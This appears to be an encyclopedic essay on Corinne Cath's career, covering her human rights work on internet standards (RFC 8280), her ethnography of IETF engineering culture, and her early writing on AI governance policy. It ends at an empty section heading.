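# Corinne Cath: from human rights advocacy in internet standards to the anthropology of technology governance

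## Early career and human rights advocacy in internet standards

Corinne Cath, who has also published as Corinne Cath-Speth, is a Dutch cultural anthropologist who studies the organisations that run the internet's infrastructure. She began her career trying to interest internet engineers in human rights, partly on behalf of ARTICLE 19, a London-based organisation that works on freedom of expression and access to information. She then wrote an Oxford doctorate about those engineers, moved on to AI governance and cloud computing, and returned to ARTICLE 19.

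### Training and first posts

Cath took a BA in anthropology and an MA in international relations at Utrecht. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Corinne Cath-Speth* page, she then took an MSc in Social Science of the Internet from October 2014 to September 2015. The philosopher Luciano Floridi supervised her MSc and later wrote with her about AI and the internet. In her doctoral thesis, *Changing Minds and Machines*, Cath-Speth (2021) explains her choice of subject. As an anthropology student she had looked at how activists use social media against injustice, and at Oxford she wanted to know what such activism looks like in the governance of infrastructure.

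Before the doctorate she also worked as a policy advisor for the US House of Representatives. The fellowship organisation Humanity in Action lists her in its 2013 Amsterdam Fellowship and its 2014 Tom Lantos Congressional Fellowship. She probably came to the House through the congressional fellowship, though that is an inference from its name and year.

After her MSc, Cath spent a year as a program officer on ARTICLE 19's "Digital Team", where her boss was Niels ten Oever. The job was in London, according to the Women's Media Center's *Corinne Cath* page. Her doctorate started in October 2016, so the post ran from roughly autumn 2015 to autumn 2016.

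### Protocols and the people who write them

Cath-Speth explains internet standards with the example of a streamed film. The film is stored on a server belonging to a company such as Netflix. To reach a television, it must cross a telecom company's network and pass through routers made by Cisco or Huawei. It may well start from a copy that a delivery company such as Akamai or Cloudflare keeps close to the viewer to reduce waiting. The film can travel through equipment that these firms built separately because they all follow the same agreed technical rules for exchanging data. A set of such rules is a protocol, here also called a standard. One protocol governs how the data travels in small packets, which the receiving device puts back together. Another encrypts the traffic on the way.

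Engineers settle many of these rules at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a private, industry-led body founded in 1986. Its participants meet three times a year and debate by email between meetings. Adopting IETF standards is voluntary, but a product that ignores them may not work with other products. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) is a sister body for longer-term research. Many of the same people take part in both, but the IRTF sets no standards. Both publish in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which includes standards as well as documents that only report or advise.

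Technical decisions about internet standards can affect human rights such as privacy. For example, the designers of QUIC, a newer protocol for moving data, had to decide whether to include a "spin bit", a signal that lets network operators measure delay. Operators need to monitor their networks, and users have an interest in privacy, so the designers had to choose between the interests of the two groups.

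### Three advocates and a research group

In October 2014, a few human rights advocates proposed to the IETF that they research how internet standards affect human rights and write guidelines to help engineers limit any harm. Cath puts the number of advocates at three in her thesis, but in *The Technology We Choose to Create*, a 2021 article from the same research, she describes two presenters and a core group of three. She names nobody in the article but describes the core group as a lawyer who ran a digital rights organisation in Brazil, a technologist at a freedom of expression organisation in the UK, and a long-time IETF engineer in the US with a background in communication rights. The descriptions fit Joana Varon, Niels ten Oever and Avri Doria, whose names appear on the group's early drafts.

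Doria's name is on the proposal presented at the IETF's meeting in Dallas in March 2015. York (2015), in *The Intersection of Human Rights…. and IETF Protocols?*, announced the session and quoted the plan. The IETF already had privacy guidance for protocol designers, and the advocates thought research in the IRTF might lead to something similar for freedom of expression and association. This led to the Human Rights Protocol Considerations group (HRPC). Civil society participants had been involved in the IETF for years but had never had their own research group. About 75 people were active in HRPC, split fairly evenly between industry, campaigning organisations and universities, and its meetings drew up to 120.

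Cath came to the group as a student. In her MSc thesis of August 2015, which was about HRPC, she asked whether engineers should build freedom of speech into protocols. She concluded that they should learn to spot where a design conflicts with a right, rather than try to hard-wire the right. During that fieldwork she and ten Oever became the group's two "penholders", who write up documents on behalf of everyone else. Cath (2016) posted a methods draft, *Human Rights Protocol Considerations Methodology*, in February 2016. A month later, ten Oever and Cath (2016) posted *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, the first version of what became RFC 8280.

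Both drafts give her affiliation as Oxford, although by her own chronology she was working at a human rights organisation that year. She was therefore studying the group, writing for it and, for a time, employed by an organisation that had helped to start it. None of this was secret, but it means that much of the published history of HRPC comes from an insider.

### RFC 8280

In October 2017, after three years of discussion and eleven in-depth reviews, ten Oever and Cath (2017) published the group's findings as RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*. They asked how protocols can help or hinder human rights, and whether guidelines could make engineers' decisions about this better informed and more transparent.

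They read the IETF's RFCs and other official documents, then used a Python tool named BigBang to scan the texts for architectural concepts they considered important. Because such a tool misses what a text only implies, they followed the scan with a second close reading. They also interviewed more than thirty people at the IETF's Dallas meeting, including current and former members of its leading bodies, working group chairs and RFC authors. They added concepts from these interviews to the next scan. They also sat in on working groups, starting at the IETF's Honolulu meeting.

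From this material they compiled a list of protocols that seemed to bear on free expression and association, and pulled out the technical concepts that kept recurring in them. They defined each concept, using the IETF's own wording where it existed, so that engineers and lawyers would at least mean the same thing by "integrity". Then they took each right apart and matched its components to the concepts. The result looks like this:

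| Right | Technical properties that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | Connectivity, privacy, security, equal treatment of all content, support for many languages and scripts, resistance to censorship, open standards, support for diverse devices and networks |
| Non-discrimination | Anonymity, privacy, pseudonymity, accessibility |
| Equal protection | Equal treatment of all content, security |
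| Political participation | Accessibility, support for many languages and scripts, resistance to censorship, connectivity |
| Cultural life, science and education | Open standards, adaptation to local languages, support for many languages and scripts, resistance to censorship, accessibility |
| Assembly and association | Connectivity, decentralisation, resistance to censorship, pseudonymity, anonymity, security |
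| Security | Reliability, confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the data), authenticity, anonymity |

Ten Oever and Cath call this an initial mapping and rightly make no claim to completeness. The links rest on existing literature and interviews with the IETF community. Users who had lost access to something were not among the three sources of data. An engineer can use a row in the table to see where to look, but not to estimate how large an effect to expect.

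The guidelines have nineteen headings, from connectivity to "outcome transparency", which concerns whether people can understand a protocol's effects, including unintended ones. The questions are easiest to follow in the revised wording of *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, which Grover and ten Oever published in 2024 as RFC 9620. These questions include whether a protocol relies on machines in the middle of the network to do part of its work, whether it leaves readable text that an operator could use to favour some traffic over other traffic, whether it will still work on a slow connection, and whether people can use their own script for any text they have to read or type. Most of the questions come with an explanation or an example, and each comes with a list of the rights at stake. For readable text in a packet's header, for instance, the rights listed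 are freedom of expression, non-discrimination and equal protection.

### From a missing signature to a blocked website

One of the cases in RFC 8280 is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses browsers need to reach them. A browser sends the name to a server called a resolver, which looks up the address. As first designed, the DNS doesn't encrypt these queries, so the networks that carry them can read which site someone wants to visit. It also provides no proof of where an answer came from, so the user's computer accepts whichever answer arrives first.

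Censors use both gaps. In China, the network returns a false reply to lookups of unwelcome sites, and the user's machine ignores the true reply that arrives a moment later. In Greece, internet providers acting on a government order stopped their customers from looking up certain names, and researchers found that the blocking went further than the law required. According to ten Oever and Cath, the publisher loses some freedom of expression, and the people who would have met on the site lose some freedom of assembly.

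DNSSEC, an extension that lets a user's machine check whether an answer is genuine, is a partial remedy. It reveals that the answer is false but does not restore access to the blocked site. In 2017 few companies that sold domain names supported it, and it fails when the user's own resolver gives the false answer. Users can switch to another resolver, but if very many do, they end up on a few big commercial ones, which creates a new point of control.

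The same case also supports a sceptical view. A US court ordered the company that had registered the WikiLeaks domain to take it down, and US customs officials made the operator of .com hand over the names of illegal gambling sites. In both instances, officials pressured companies within their reach instead of exploiting a technical gap, and DNSSEC does not protect against that, as ten Oever and Cath acknowledge. They point to Namecoin, an alternative system with technical auditing of who owns a name, but add that it has problems of its own.

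### The moral argument

RFC 8280 is mostly a practical document. Cath and Floridi had made the philosophical case a year earlier in *The Design of the Internet's Architecture by the Internet Engineering Task Force* (2016), which defended three claims about the IETF. They also used thirty interviews from 2015 and described the interviewees in almost the same words as RFC 8280 does. The two works therefore probably share much of their data and should not count as independent evidence.

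They begin by arguing that standards work is political. Engineers built the internet on the principles of openness, interoperability, redundancy and "end-to-end" design, which keeps the intelligence at the edges of the network. The engineers could have built a network with proprietary protocols and central control, so their choice expressed a view of what the internet is for. The IETF acknowledges in its mission statement that the internet "isn't value-neutral". It has also acted on values since the internet was designed. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013, it declared pervasive monitoring an attack on the internet. In December 2015 it approved "451", an error code named after Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, which a website can show when it withholds a page for legal reasons. Some engineers had dismissed the code as political theatre because machines had no obvious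 use for it, but its usefulness to civil society helped it win approval.

Cath and Floridi conclude from such episodes that a value gets into a protocol when there is a clear technical reason for it, it meets no strong commercial or political resistance, and it fits the engineers' picture of an open, connected network. They think the 451 episode shows that the requirement for a technical reason is loosening.

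The internet matters more and more for the exercise of rights, and IETF protocols largely determine what people can do on it. The IETF has already protected some rights when it chose to. The argument is that its global influence now obliges it to stop choosing which rights to protect and to follow the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the most widely accepted list. Many of the engineers disagreed. One told Cath, as a dark joke, that a conscientious engineer would never write a procedure to destroy Baghdad, but would write one to destroy a city and let the user fill in the name.

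Cath and Floridi propose that the IETF meet the obligation through "responsibility-by-design", a term they take from earlier writers. Engineers would have to consider and document how a design might affect human rights, as they already did for security and privacy, but nobody would dictate the design. This position falls between those of two earlier papers. David Clark and colleagues wanted designs flexible enough for people with different interests to contest the outcome in each place, a process they called "tussle". Ian Brown and colleagues wanted engineers to build in universal values from the start. Cath and Floridi stop short of prescribing designs for practical reasons. Countries interpret rights differently, while engineers need narrow definitions. The IETF also has no mandate to make law, and if it tried to impose rights through code, large companies or states might leave and split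 the network.

Besides the written considerations, they recommend that more engineers from human rights organisations take part in the IETF and that the IETF keep its four founding principles.

The argument is stronger on politics than on duty. The IETF has sometimes protected privacy, which shows that it can, and perhaps that it should explain itself when it doesn't. A duty that covers the whole Declaration needs further argument, and is hard to reconcile with the admission that the IETF lacks the legitimacy to act as a lawmaker. The proposed remedy, a human rights section in standards, is also weak compared with the duty. Cath and Floridi grant that implementers can ignore a standard's security and privacy considerations, and a human rights section would be no harder to ignore. Their three conditions also imply that the IETF is least likely to act when a powerful company objects, which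 is when users might most need it to.

### Are protocols the right place?

The best-known objection came from Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei, two scholars of internet governance. In *Requiem for a Dream* (2019), they argue that human rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement, secured by laws, courts and political struggles, and that a well-designed protocol cannot replace these. They also argue that the idea that rights can be won or lost in the internet's architecture oversimplifies how technology and society affect each other. The paper includes two short case studies on standards and rights, and they read them as evidence against some of the advocates' claims.

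Mueller and Badiei's criticism of determinism applies to some of the rhetoric around the document. When RFC 8280 came out, ARTICLE 19's *Internet protocol community has a new tool to respect human rights* quoted ten Oever, by then the organisation's Head of Digital, as saying that engineers now had clear guidelines and that "This makes the Internet a more rights respecting environment". Publishing a set of questions does not do that by itself. RFC 8280 also suggests that human rights are "ingrained in" the internet's architecture, which is a strongly deterministic claim. Elsewhere, however, it states that connectivity is necessary but not sufficient for the exercise of rights, and that no technology can ever be fully equated with a right, which Mueller and Badiei would have little reason to dispute.

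Cath replied to the critics in her doctoral work. She observes that they blame the advocates' failure on the advocates' framing and mention the culture of the IETF only in passing. She asks why the engineers turned the advocates down, and treats that refusal as a political choice. This is a good question, but answering it does not answer the critics' main objection. She also partly agrees with the critics, warning readers not to take at face value the claim that technical improvements can protect rights immediately.

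Cath-Speth also describes a case in which advocacy helped change a protocol. Web-RTC, which many video calls in web browsers use, sometimes leaked addresses that could identify the people on a call. IETF engineers had known about the leak for some time. Around 2018 the advocates argued that it could endanger whistle-blowers and people living under repressive governments, and according to Cath-Speth they were instrumental in the updates that followed. The updates did not secure anyone's right to privacy, and governments could still use other means of surveillance. But they closed off one way of finding people, which a court ruling could not have done. Mueller and Badiei seem right about where rights come from, but that doesn't mean work on protocols is wasted. In the DNS case too, law and politics determined whether there was a censor, but the design of the protocol affected how easily a censor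 could act unseen.

### The later guidelines

RFC 9620, by Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever, partly addresses the critics' objections. In the introduction, they warn that design alone does not determine a protocol's impact, and that a full assessment must also cover how people implement and use it. The revision replaces the 2017 guidelines but leaves the background research unchanged. It also describes five ways to review a draft standard: working through the questionnaire, reading the draft closely for likely effects, interviewing its authors or other experts, talking to the people it affects, and studying running code to see what the protocol does in practice. The last two draw on evidence from outside the standards documents and the IETF community, which were the sources for RFC 8280. Grover and ten Oever acknowledge that when reviewers talk to affected people, it can be hard to attribute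 a particular change to one protocol, especially if few people use it yet. They advise reviewers to start early because a review at the last stage seldom changes much.

The questions do not recommend a particular design, and engineers remain free to ignore them. Both RFCs are informational documents that record the consensus of a research group, and under the IRTF's rules neither can become a standard. Few later RFCs have included a human rights section. Cath did not help write the revision. The IETF's *Corinne Cath* page lists only one other RFC under her name, a 2022 report on a workshop about analysing the IETF's own data.

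## An ethnography of the engineers who write internet standards

Very few engineers used RFC 8280 after it came out in October 2017. Cath was by then a year into a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute. The engineers' resistance became her subject, and she looked for its cause in the culture of the IETF.

### The doctorate and its design

Victoria Nash and Gina Neff supervised the doctorate, which ran from October 2016 to July 2021. Floridi helped Cath get a place in the first doctoral cohort of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which gave her a full scholarship. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, funded her in the last year, and Exeter College helped pay for the fieldwork. She also took paid research jobs on AI policy, none of them about the IETF.

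Cath-Speth first planned to compare human rights advocacy in three organisations: the IETF, the body that coordinates domain names (ICANN), and the UN's telecoms agency (the ITU). She didn't have the resources, so she studied only the IETF, where she already had contacts and where the human rights work had run longest. Her research question was "What role does IETF culture play in its infrastructural politics?" She uses "culture" to mean the loose set of assumptions, values and habits that a group shares, which influences what each member does without determining it.

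Ethnographers call this kind of project "studying up" because the people studied have more power than the researcher. Cath took minutes for working groups, booked dinners for the human rights group and followed the advocates from meeting to meeting. She collected more than 500 documents and read up to about 20 mailing lists. IETF participants say the quickest way to get a reply on a list is to post something wrong, so she sometimes asked questions she knew would irritate people.

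She also held 65 interviews, 35 with people directly engaged in the human rights work and 30 with others at the IETF. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. She stopped hearing new themes at around the fiftieth interview but continued because she worried about reaching only the loudest supporters and opponents. About 70 per cent of her interviewees were men and 80 per cent were white. She chose not to correct for this because the IETF itself is lopsided.

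The thesis reports three years of fieldwork, from 2017 to 2020, while Cath's 2021 journal article reports two years of ethnography and the same 65 interviews. She doesn't explain the difference, but the article probably counts only the second and third years of her doctorate. According to the timetable in the thesis, she spent the first year on technical training, archives and mailing lists, then did all the interviews and attended all the in-person meetings in the next two. The thesis probably also counts the fourth year, when she only followed discussions online to check her findings.

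### Arguing and drinking

The IETF's official guide warns newcomers that people there can be rude, and one advocate recalled hearing in a training session that this was because "passionate men like to argue loudly". According to Cath-Speth, many engineers believe that hard argument produces good protocols. One senior engineer told her that if people became too sensitive, "we cannot have the arguments we have to have".

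The advocates ran into this when they reviewed a draft about checking the people who register domain names against local laws. They warned that the draft could help governments censor. An engineer advised the working group to ignore their text as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction", and added that this would be the last message from that side. Human rights organisations, which are normally diplomatic, would consider such a reply an insult, and some of the advocates stopped trying.

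Much of the real business happens in bars. People working on a newer version of the Internet Protocol held an invitation-only gathering known as the "Scotch BoF" ("birds of a feather"), to which everyone had to bring a bottle. An interviewee explained that engineers learn whom to trust by having beers together. When an engineer at Comcast has a terrible problem, he can then call someone he trusts at its competitor Verizon and ask for a favour that his boss would fire him for requesting.

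This helps keep the internet running, but it works less well for people who feel out of place in the room. One woman in the human rights group described standing among hundreds of men and a handful of women as "definitely weird". The advocates also needed these friendships more than most, because they carried no network traffic that would give their opinions weight. Engineers listened more carefully to someone from Google or Cisco, even though everyone at the IETF officially speaks only as an individual.

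At least some insiders regard this barrier as useful. When Cath pressed a senior engineer about its effects, he said that the IETF could not explain to the entire planet why each idea was a bad one, so it was important to make people put in some effort to come.

### "We do not do politics"

The second of her three findings concerns an unofficial IETF motto, "We do not do politics". In one heated exchange, a senior engineer told an advocate that his protocols involved no humans. The advocate pointed at the engineer, asked whether he was a Martian, and said "it is you!", meaning that the engineer was the human involved.

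The engineer's argument was common. Many of the IETF's protocols carry data between machines, and an engineer working at that level sees whether packets arrive. Cath replies that email and video calls also run on IETF protocols, and that engineers kept making the argument after the advocates had pointed this out.

She then traces how the IETF came to turn human rights down. The advocates started with freedom of expression and association, partly because a US government grant to one advocate's employer covered this work. From 2014 to 2016 some engineers objected to picking out particular rights, because they thought a neutral engineering organisation should consider all of them. They did not want to keep rights out at this point, and the advocates agreed to use the Universal Declaration and the two main UN treaties that go with it.

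That decision caused problems because international human rights law places its duties mainly on states. Between 2016 and 2018, engineers began to argue that the law therefore didn't apply to the IETF, which was not even a legal entity at the time. From 2018 to 2020, many of them saw the human rights work as a danger. They feared that if governments noticed the IETF was discussing rights, they might want a say in it, and the IETF might end up like the ITU. One engineer imagined having to address a "Madame Chairwoman" about the remarks of "the gentleman from Slowbovia".

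The first RFC with a human rights section came out in 2019 and describes a way of securing connections with passwords. Its author wrote that the most fundamental human right is to protect oneself, gave the right to bear arms as an example, and offered the protocol as a weapon against "criminals, governments, lawyers, etc." The Universal Declaration contains no right to bear arms. Cath sees the section as a sign of how engineers reshaped human rights to fit their own politics.

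### Engineered innocence

Her best-known concept, "engineered innocence", comes from the same chapter. It is "a deliberately and socially constructed position of blamelessness" for the effects of technical decisions. Cath contrasts it with the work of scholars such as Gabriella Coleman and Ben Green, who in her reading assume that technologists do not recognise their own power. She thinks the engineers recognise their power and find it useful to deny it.

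The difference matters for anyone trying to change engineers' minds. A document explaining the social effects of protocols, which is more or less what RFC 8280 was, should help if engineers don't know about those effects, but it will not do much if they already know and have reasons to keep quiet.

Her main evidence is the gap between what engineers said in public and in private. On mailing lists they insisted that protocols were not political, but in interviews many told her the opposite. One called the official line "a fig leaf", adding that "we do do politics, we just don't tell anybody". They feared that candour would put off sponsors, attract regulators or split the membership. One mentioned the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body that had ended up with a rival.

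This is good evidence that some engineers were not naive, but it is harder to say how many. Cath had to protect her interviewees, so readers can't compare a private admission with the same person's public emails, and she doesn't count how many of the 65 made one. She grants that some engineers sincerely believe their work is neutral. She also writes at one point that engineers identify so closely with their machines that they stop seeing their own part in the work, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate pose.

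Some of the silence may also have a more respectable motive. One engineer thought it reasonable to worry that the IETF would be claiming an authority it did not have. Cath and Floridi had accepted a version of this argument about the IETF's mandate in 2016, when they declined to ask the IETF to make law through code. "Innocence" is the wrong word for this position, because an engineer can know that protocols have political effects and still think that an unelected group of company employees should be slow to act on political aims.

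### Protocols that do not prescribe

The third finding, which Cath sets out most fully in the journal article, is about responsibility. IETF engineers believe that a protocol should not prescribe how people use it, and they like to say there are no "protocol police". One of them wrote that an RFC is advice on how to connect with others: "It's still your network; you can make your own rules if you want." The engineers felt that the advocates, who wanted standards to protect rights, were asking the IETF to give orders.

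The advocates and the engineers often used the same words for different things. Advocates took connectivity to mean connecting people, while many engineers took it to mean connecting machines and thought more of it was always better. One engineer said bluntly that "Connectivity is about money", and pointed out that Google had a financial interest in QUIC, the newer protocol for moving data.

Cath argues that refusing to prescribe is itself a choice about society. She quotes an engineer on why the IETF did not build a "Catenet", an alternative design with firm borders between networks. It might have worked about as well, but it would have created more points where someone could control traffic. The engineers preferred a network with less control, which is a political preference even though it is a popular one.

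A story in Cath-Speth's thesis shows a practical problem with relying on volunteers. Browsers still sent a website's name in readable text when they opened an encrypted connection. An engineer who wanted to fix this heard that it was a lot of work for little gain, since the Domain Name System leaked the same name anyway. The people responsible for the Domain Name System said that fixing their leak was also a lot of work, and that the encrypted connection would still leak the name.

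The engineers have a point that problems often depend on how a protocol is used. Nine of them tested the human rights guidelines on their own protocols and thought most of the problems they found arose later, when companies put a protocol into service. But those companies also inherit any leak in the protocol's design, and they cannot easily repair it. The belief in non-prescription is reasonable for many decisions, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a known flaw in a design.

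Some people in the human rights group joked about all this. In 2021 they published an April Fools' RFC that established the Protocol Police, and then made it into a graduation present for Cath.

### The Web-RTC leak

The engineers did fix one leak that the advocates took up. Web-RTC finds devices' network addresses so that it can connect video calls between browsers. A website could also misuse it to obtain a visitor's private address, the one a device has inside a home or office network. These addresses tend to persist, so the site could use them to recognise a device over time and perhaps work out who owned it.

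According to Cath-Speth, the advocates' warnings about who might get hurt helped get part of the problem fixed. This is compatible with her thesis about why engineers reject human rights. In the final abstract, she writes that engineers intervene in human rights matters mainly when their own political commitments are under threat. Those commitments include privacy and freedom from government interference, and Web-RTC had a privacy flaw that could expose people to their governments. Engineers could therefore want the flaw fixed without accepting the Universal Declaration or any duty under it.

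Things went very differently in the summer of 2020, when two advocates proposed that RFCs stop using terms such as "master" and "slave" for machines. Privacy was not at stake, and some engineers saw the proposal as an attack on free expression. The argument became so bad that the IETF's chair muted the thread on the main mailing list, something she thought might never have happened before.

The contrast supports Cath's explanation, but the explanation is hard to refute. Any outcome can be attributed afterwards to whether the issue suited the engineers' culture, unless the issues that suit it are identified in advance. It helps that she lists the engineers' commitments independently of Web-RTC. The clearest counter-example would be a success for the advocates on discrimination or equality, which she says the engineers rarely discussed. The Web-RTC case is evidence against the more pessimistic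 view that advocates can achieve nothing at the IETF, because the engineers had known about the leak but acted only after someone described the people it endangered.

### Her own informant

Cath was studying how people received a document that she had co-written, and she had worked for one of the organisations behind it. She remained its penholder during the first year of her doctorate, reasoning that penholders record a group's views and don't steer them. Her ties to the advocates continued afterwards. With ten Oever, Mallory Knodel and Ulrike Uhlig she published *How the Internet Really Works* (2020), a guide to protocols, privacy and censorship illustrated with cats. She also belonged to the Public Interest Technology Group, a circle of technologists and advocates. In an interview with Response-ability.tech, she recommended the book and the group and called for a well-funded counterweight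 to corporate influence over the internet.

Cath-Speth discusses the problem openly and presents her history as an advantage, borrowing from the anthropologists George Marcus and Michael Fischer the idea of being one's "own informant". She knew that the organisations working together at the IETF sometimes competed for the same funding, which an outsider could easily have missed. She says that nobody else in the human rights work was less inclined than she was to take the advocates' premises at face value. As precautions, she announced her changes of employer, mostly watched during the first year, avoided setting agendas and asked participants to comment on her findings.

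These are sensible answers to the worry that she misunderstood or misreported people. Cath also co-wrote the guidelines, so she has a stake in whether readers blame the document or its audience, and she mostly blames the audience. She does criticise the advocates for copying the IETF's templates and procedures to look rigorous, which tied them to the habits they wanted to change. "Playing by the book", one of them told her, "got us nowhere". But that is a criticism of tactics, and she spends much less time on the possibility that engineers found the guidelines of little use.

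The nine engineers who tested the human rights guidelines said the exercise had made them aware of unexpected social effects, but they doubted that the IETF was the place to deal with most of them. Cath takes this as further evidence of the IETF's culture, but it could also be a fair assessment of the guidelines. Engineers may also have neglected the guidelines simply because they were optional. The advocates had modelled their document on the IETF's privacy guidance, which is also optional, and Cath notes that engineers have not widely adopted that either. If engineers neglect optional guidance about a value they care about, their neglect of the human rights guidance doesn't show much about their attitude to human rights. The hostility Cath recorded in meetings and emails is better evidence for her argument than the low uptake of RFC 8280. Someone without a stake in the document would be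 better placed to separate these causes.

### Open, fair and overstudied?

Much of the earlier scholarship on the IETF is admiring. Janet Abbate described it as inclusive or fair, as did Lee Bygrave and Terje Michaelsen, and others have treated it as a model for governing technology. Its free documents, public mailing lists and lack of a membership fee support that view. Cath-Speth accepts that the procedures are open but denies that the organisation is open. One advocate from South-East Asia had to apply for a visa a month before every meeting and spend a week on the paperwork. Only about ten per cent of attendees at a typical meeting were women.

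Her evidence is strong enough to refute the idea that open procedures guarantee open participation, but it doesn't show that the IETF is worse than the alternatives. One engineer told her that it was by far the most accessible standards organisation. She can't really test this, because she had to give up the comparison with ICANN and the ITU. Many engineers attributed the figure to the shortage of women in network engineering generally, and she doesn't separate that from the effect of IETF culture. The women she interviewed pointed to hostility at the IETF itself, and they were in a better position to know, but we can't tell from their accounts how much of the gap it causes.

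Other scholars complained that researchers had paid the IETF too much attention, like people looking for their keys under the lamppost. Cath cites Laura DeNardis, Michel van Eeten and Milton Mueller, among others, for this view. She replies that researchers had examined the politics of the protocols at length but had hardly looked at the culture of the people who write them. She seems right. The admiring descriptions of the IETF had survived partly because few scholars had spent much time at its meetings.

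### What the engineers made of it

The engineers' reactions to Cath were mixed from the start. When she told a meeting of network operators in 2016 that they should think about how their work affected society, one of them remarked to his neighbour that a "young female anthropologist pushes all the wrong buttons". Some IETF participants called her research "anecdotal" because it did not use statistics. Others asked for her advice on dealing with harassment and invited her to join groups that were trying to improve the culture. She declined to join these groups during her fieldwork.

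In November 2022 the IRTF gave Cath its Applied Networking Research Prize, which recognises new ideas in networking. Cath (2022) recounts in *How can we understand the current and future state of the Internet's architecture?* that she collected it at the IETF's London meeting and was, as far as she knew, the first to win for an ethnography of the IETF. She chose to present her work on non-prescription. In her slides, she told the audience that engineers valued freedom, autonomy, growth and choice, and that these beliefs strengthened their resistance to human rights. She reported that the audience was interested and asked several questions, and that people urged her to keep taking part, "even if we do not always find 'rough consensus'".

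She returned to the subject in *Loud Men Talking Loudly*, a report she wrote as a fellow of the Critical Infrastructure Lab at the University of Amsterdam, again using the IETF as her case study. SICT Doctoral School's *Loud Men, Speaking Loudly* announced a talk in which she applied the findings to environmental activists. She argued that internet governance organisations make it hard to raise the environmental effects of technology because they treat highly technical decisions as apolitical. Environmental campaigners would make a useful test of her theory, since they would arrive at the IETF without RFC 8280.

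## Writing on AI governance and AI ethics

During her doctorate, Cath also built up a body of work on AI. She held her paid research jobs on AI policy in the first two years, for civil society organisations she doesn't name. She also took part in university research for large social media companies, and later drew on that experience to criticise how companies fund AI ethics.

### Three reports on the "good AI society"

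In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), Cath, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, Cath's former master's supervisor, compared three official reports on AI from 2016. The reports came from the White House's science office, the House of Commons' science committee and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, whose report was still a draft. They asked what kind of "good AI society" each institution had in mind, what it expected of government, companies and researchers, and where its recommendations fell short.

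The White House saw AI mainly as a source of innovation and growth. It wanted light regulation within existing rules, such as those for cars and aircraft, and hoped that transparency would resolve many ethical problems. Cath and colleagues objected that the White House recommended no specific method for making AI systems transparent. It also called for unbiased data without saying who would have the authority to declare a dataset unbiased. They thought its reliance on self-regulation would favour industry's goals over everyone else's. They praised its public workshops and its research plan, the only detailed one of the three.

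The members of the European Parliament were more willing to legislate. They proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, an EU-wide register of smart robots and a non-binding ethical charter for designers, and they considered a tax to replace revenue lost to automation. Their draft dealt almost entirely with robots and left out AI without a body, such as a program that decides on loan applications. Cath and colleagues regretted that the draft's guiding principles included neither transparency nor accountability.

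The British MPs wanted a permanent Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute to develop principles and encourage public debate. Cath and colleagues called this "an excellent suggestion", but found no long-term strategy behind it. They noted that the committee seemed to have visited only one AI company, Google DeepMind. All five authors held posts at the Turing Institute. They attached a disclosure to their praise, but the published footnote is garbled and doesn't explain the connection.

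Cath and colleagues' main complaint was that all three institutions listed sensible values and tasks, but none described the society it wanted AI to help build. They feared that companies would then decide this by default. They also suspected that governments were using ethics training and public education to pass responsibility on to companies and citizens.

They proposed that governments start an international process, with companies, researchers and civil society, that would lead to an independent Council on AI and Data Ethics. The council would first describe the future that people want and then advise on how to get there. They also wanted human dignity to guide the design of AI policy, because European data protection law and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already rely on it.

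Both proposals are rather thin. The authors admit that many people consider dignity an empty concept, and they don't work through a dispute it would settle, such as whether a welfare office may rank claimants by their risk of fraud. They cite the internet's standards bodies as proof that a council could work. Cath went on to study one of these bodies for years and concluded that its open procedures kept many people out. If she was right, it is a poor model for a council that is supposed to put everyone on an equal footing.

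The comparison is now out of date. The EU adopted a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, while the US Congress has not passed one and the White House has used executive orders and voluntary agreements with companies. The UK government set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Floridi and Taddeo, but not Cath, co-authored *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), which returns to the comparison but covers only the EU and the US.

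### The limits of law, ethics and technical fixes

In 2018 Cath, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi edited a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on governing AI. Its eight articles came from three workshops they had organised in Oxford and London. The workshops covered ethical governance, ways to explain an algorithm's decisions, and auditing, which means checking a system's inputs and outputs instead of trying to understand its inner workings.

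Cath wrote the introduction, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, alone. She uses the issue's articles to show that each of the usual remedies falls short. Laws can be too narrow. Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argue that European data protection law offers solid principles but only partly solves many problems of machine learning. Ethical principles are often vague, and nobody enforces them. Technical measures can strip a complicated idea of most of its meaning. For example, an engineer might define fairness as equal error rates for two groups, then call a system fair without asking whether anyone should use it. Cath cites a warning from the computer scientists Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that using social concepts to label simple statistics misleads policymakers about how easy it is to build ethics into software.

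She doesn't conclude that these remedies are useless, but she wants people to ask who sets the agenda for AI governance, what cultural assumptions come with it, and who benefits. She thinks a few American companies have too much say in setting that agenda. Of the 52 experts the European Commission had just appointed to advise it on AI, she counted almost half from industry, 17 from universities and only four from civil society. When Facebook's chief executive testified in the US Senate about the misuse of users' data, several senators asked him how his own company should be regulated.

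Companies justify this role partly by presenting AI as too complicated for outsiders to understand. Cath responds by citing an article by Joshua Kroll, who argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Kroll would call it malpractice when someone uses a system they can't account for and it does harm.

Most of Cath's evidence shows that companies had seats on committees and the attention of senators, but not that they changed a particular rule. She does cite a newspaper report that members of the European Parliament had copied lobbyists' demands into law, which comes closer to showing influence over rules. She was still friendly towards the companies, calling their efforts on AI principles "laudable" and saying that her argument did not dismiss their work. But she already wanted to discuss how they made their money. In the announcement of the issue, the Oxford Internet Institute's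 *Governing artificial intelligence* (2018), she listed "data-driven business models" among the hard questions.

### Floridi and the city registers

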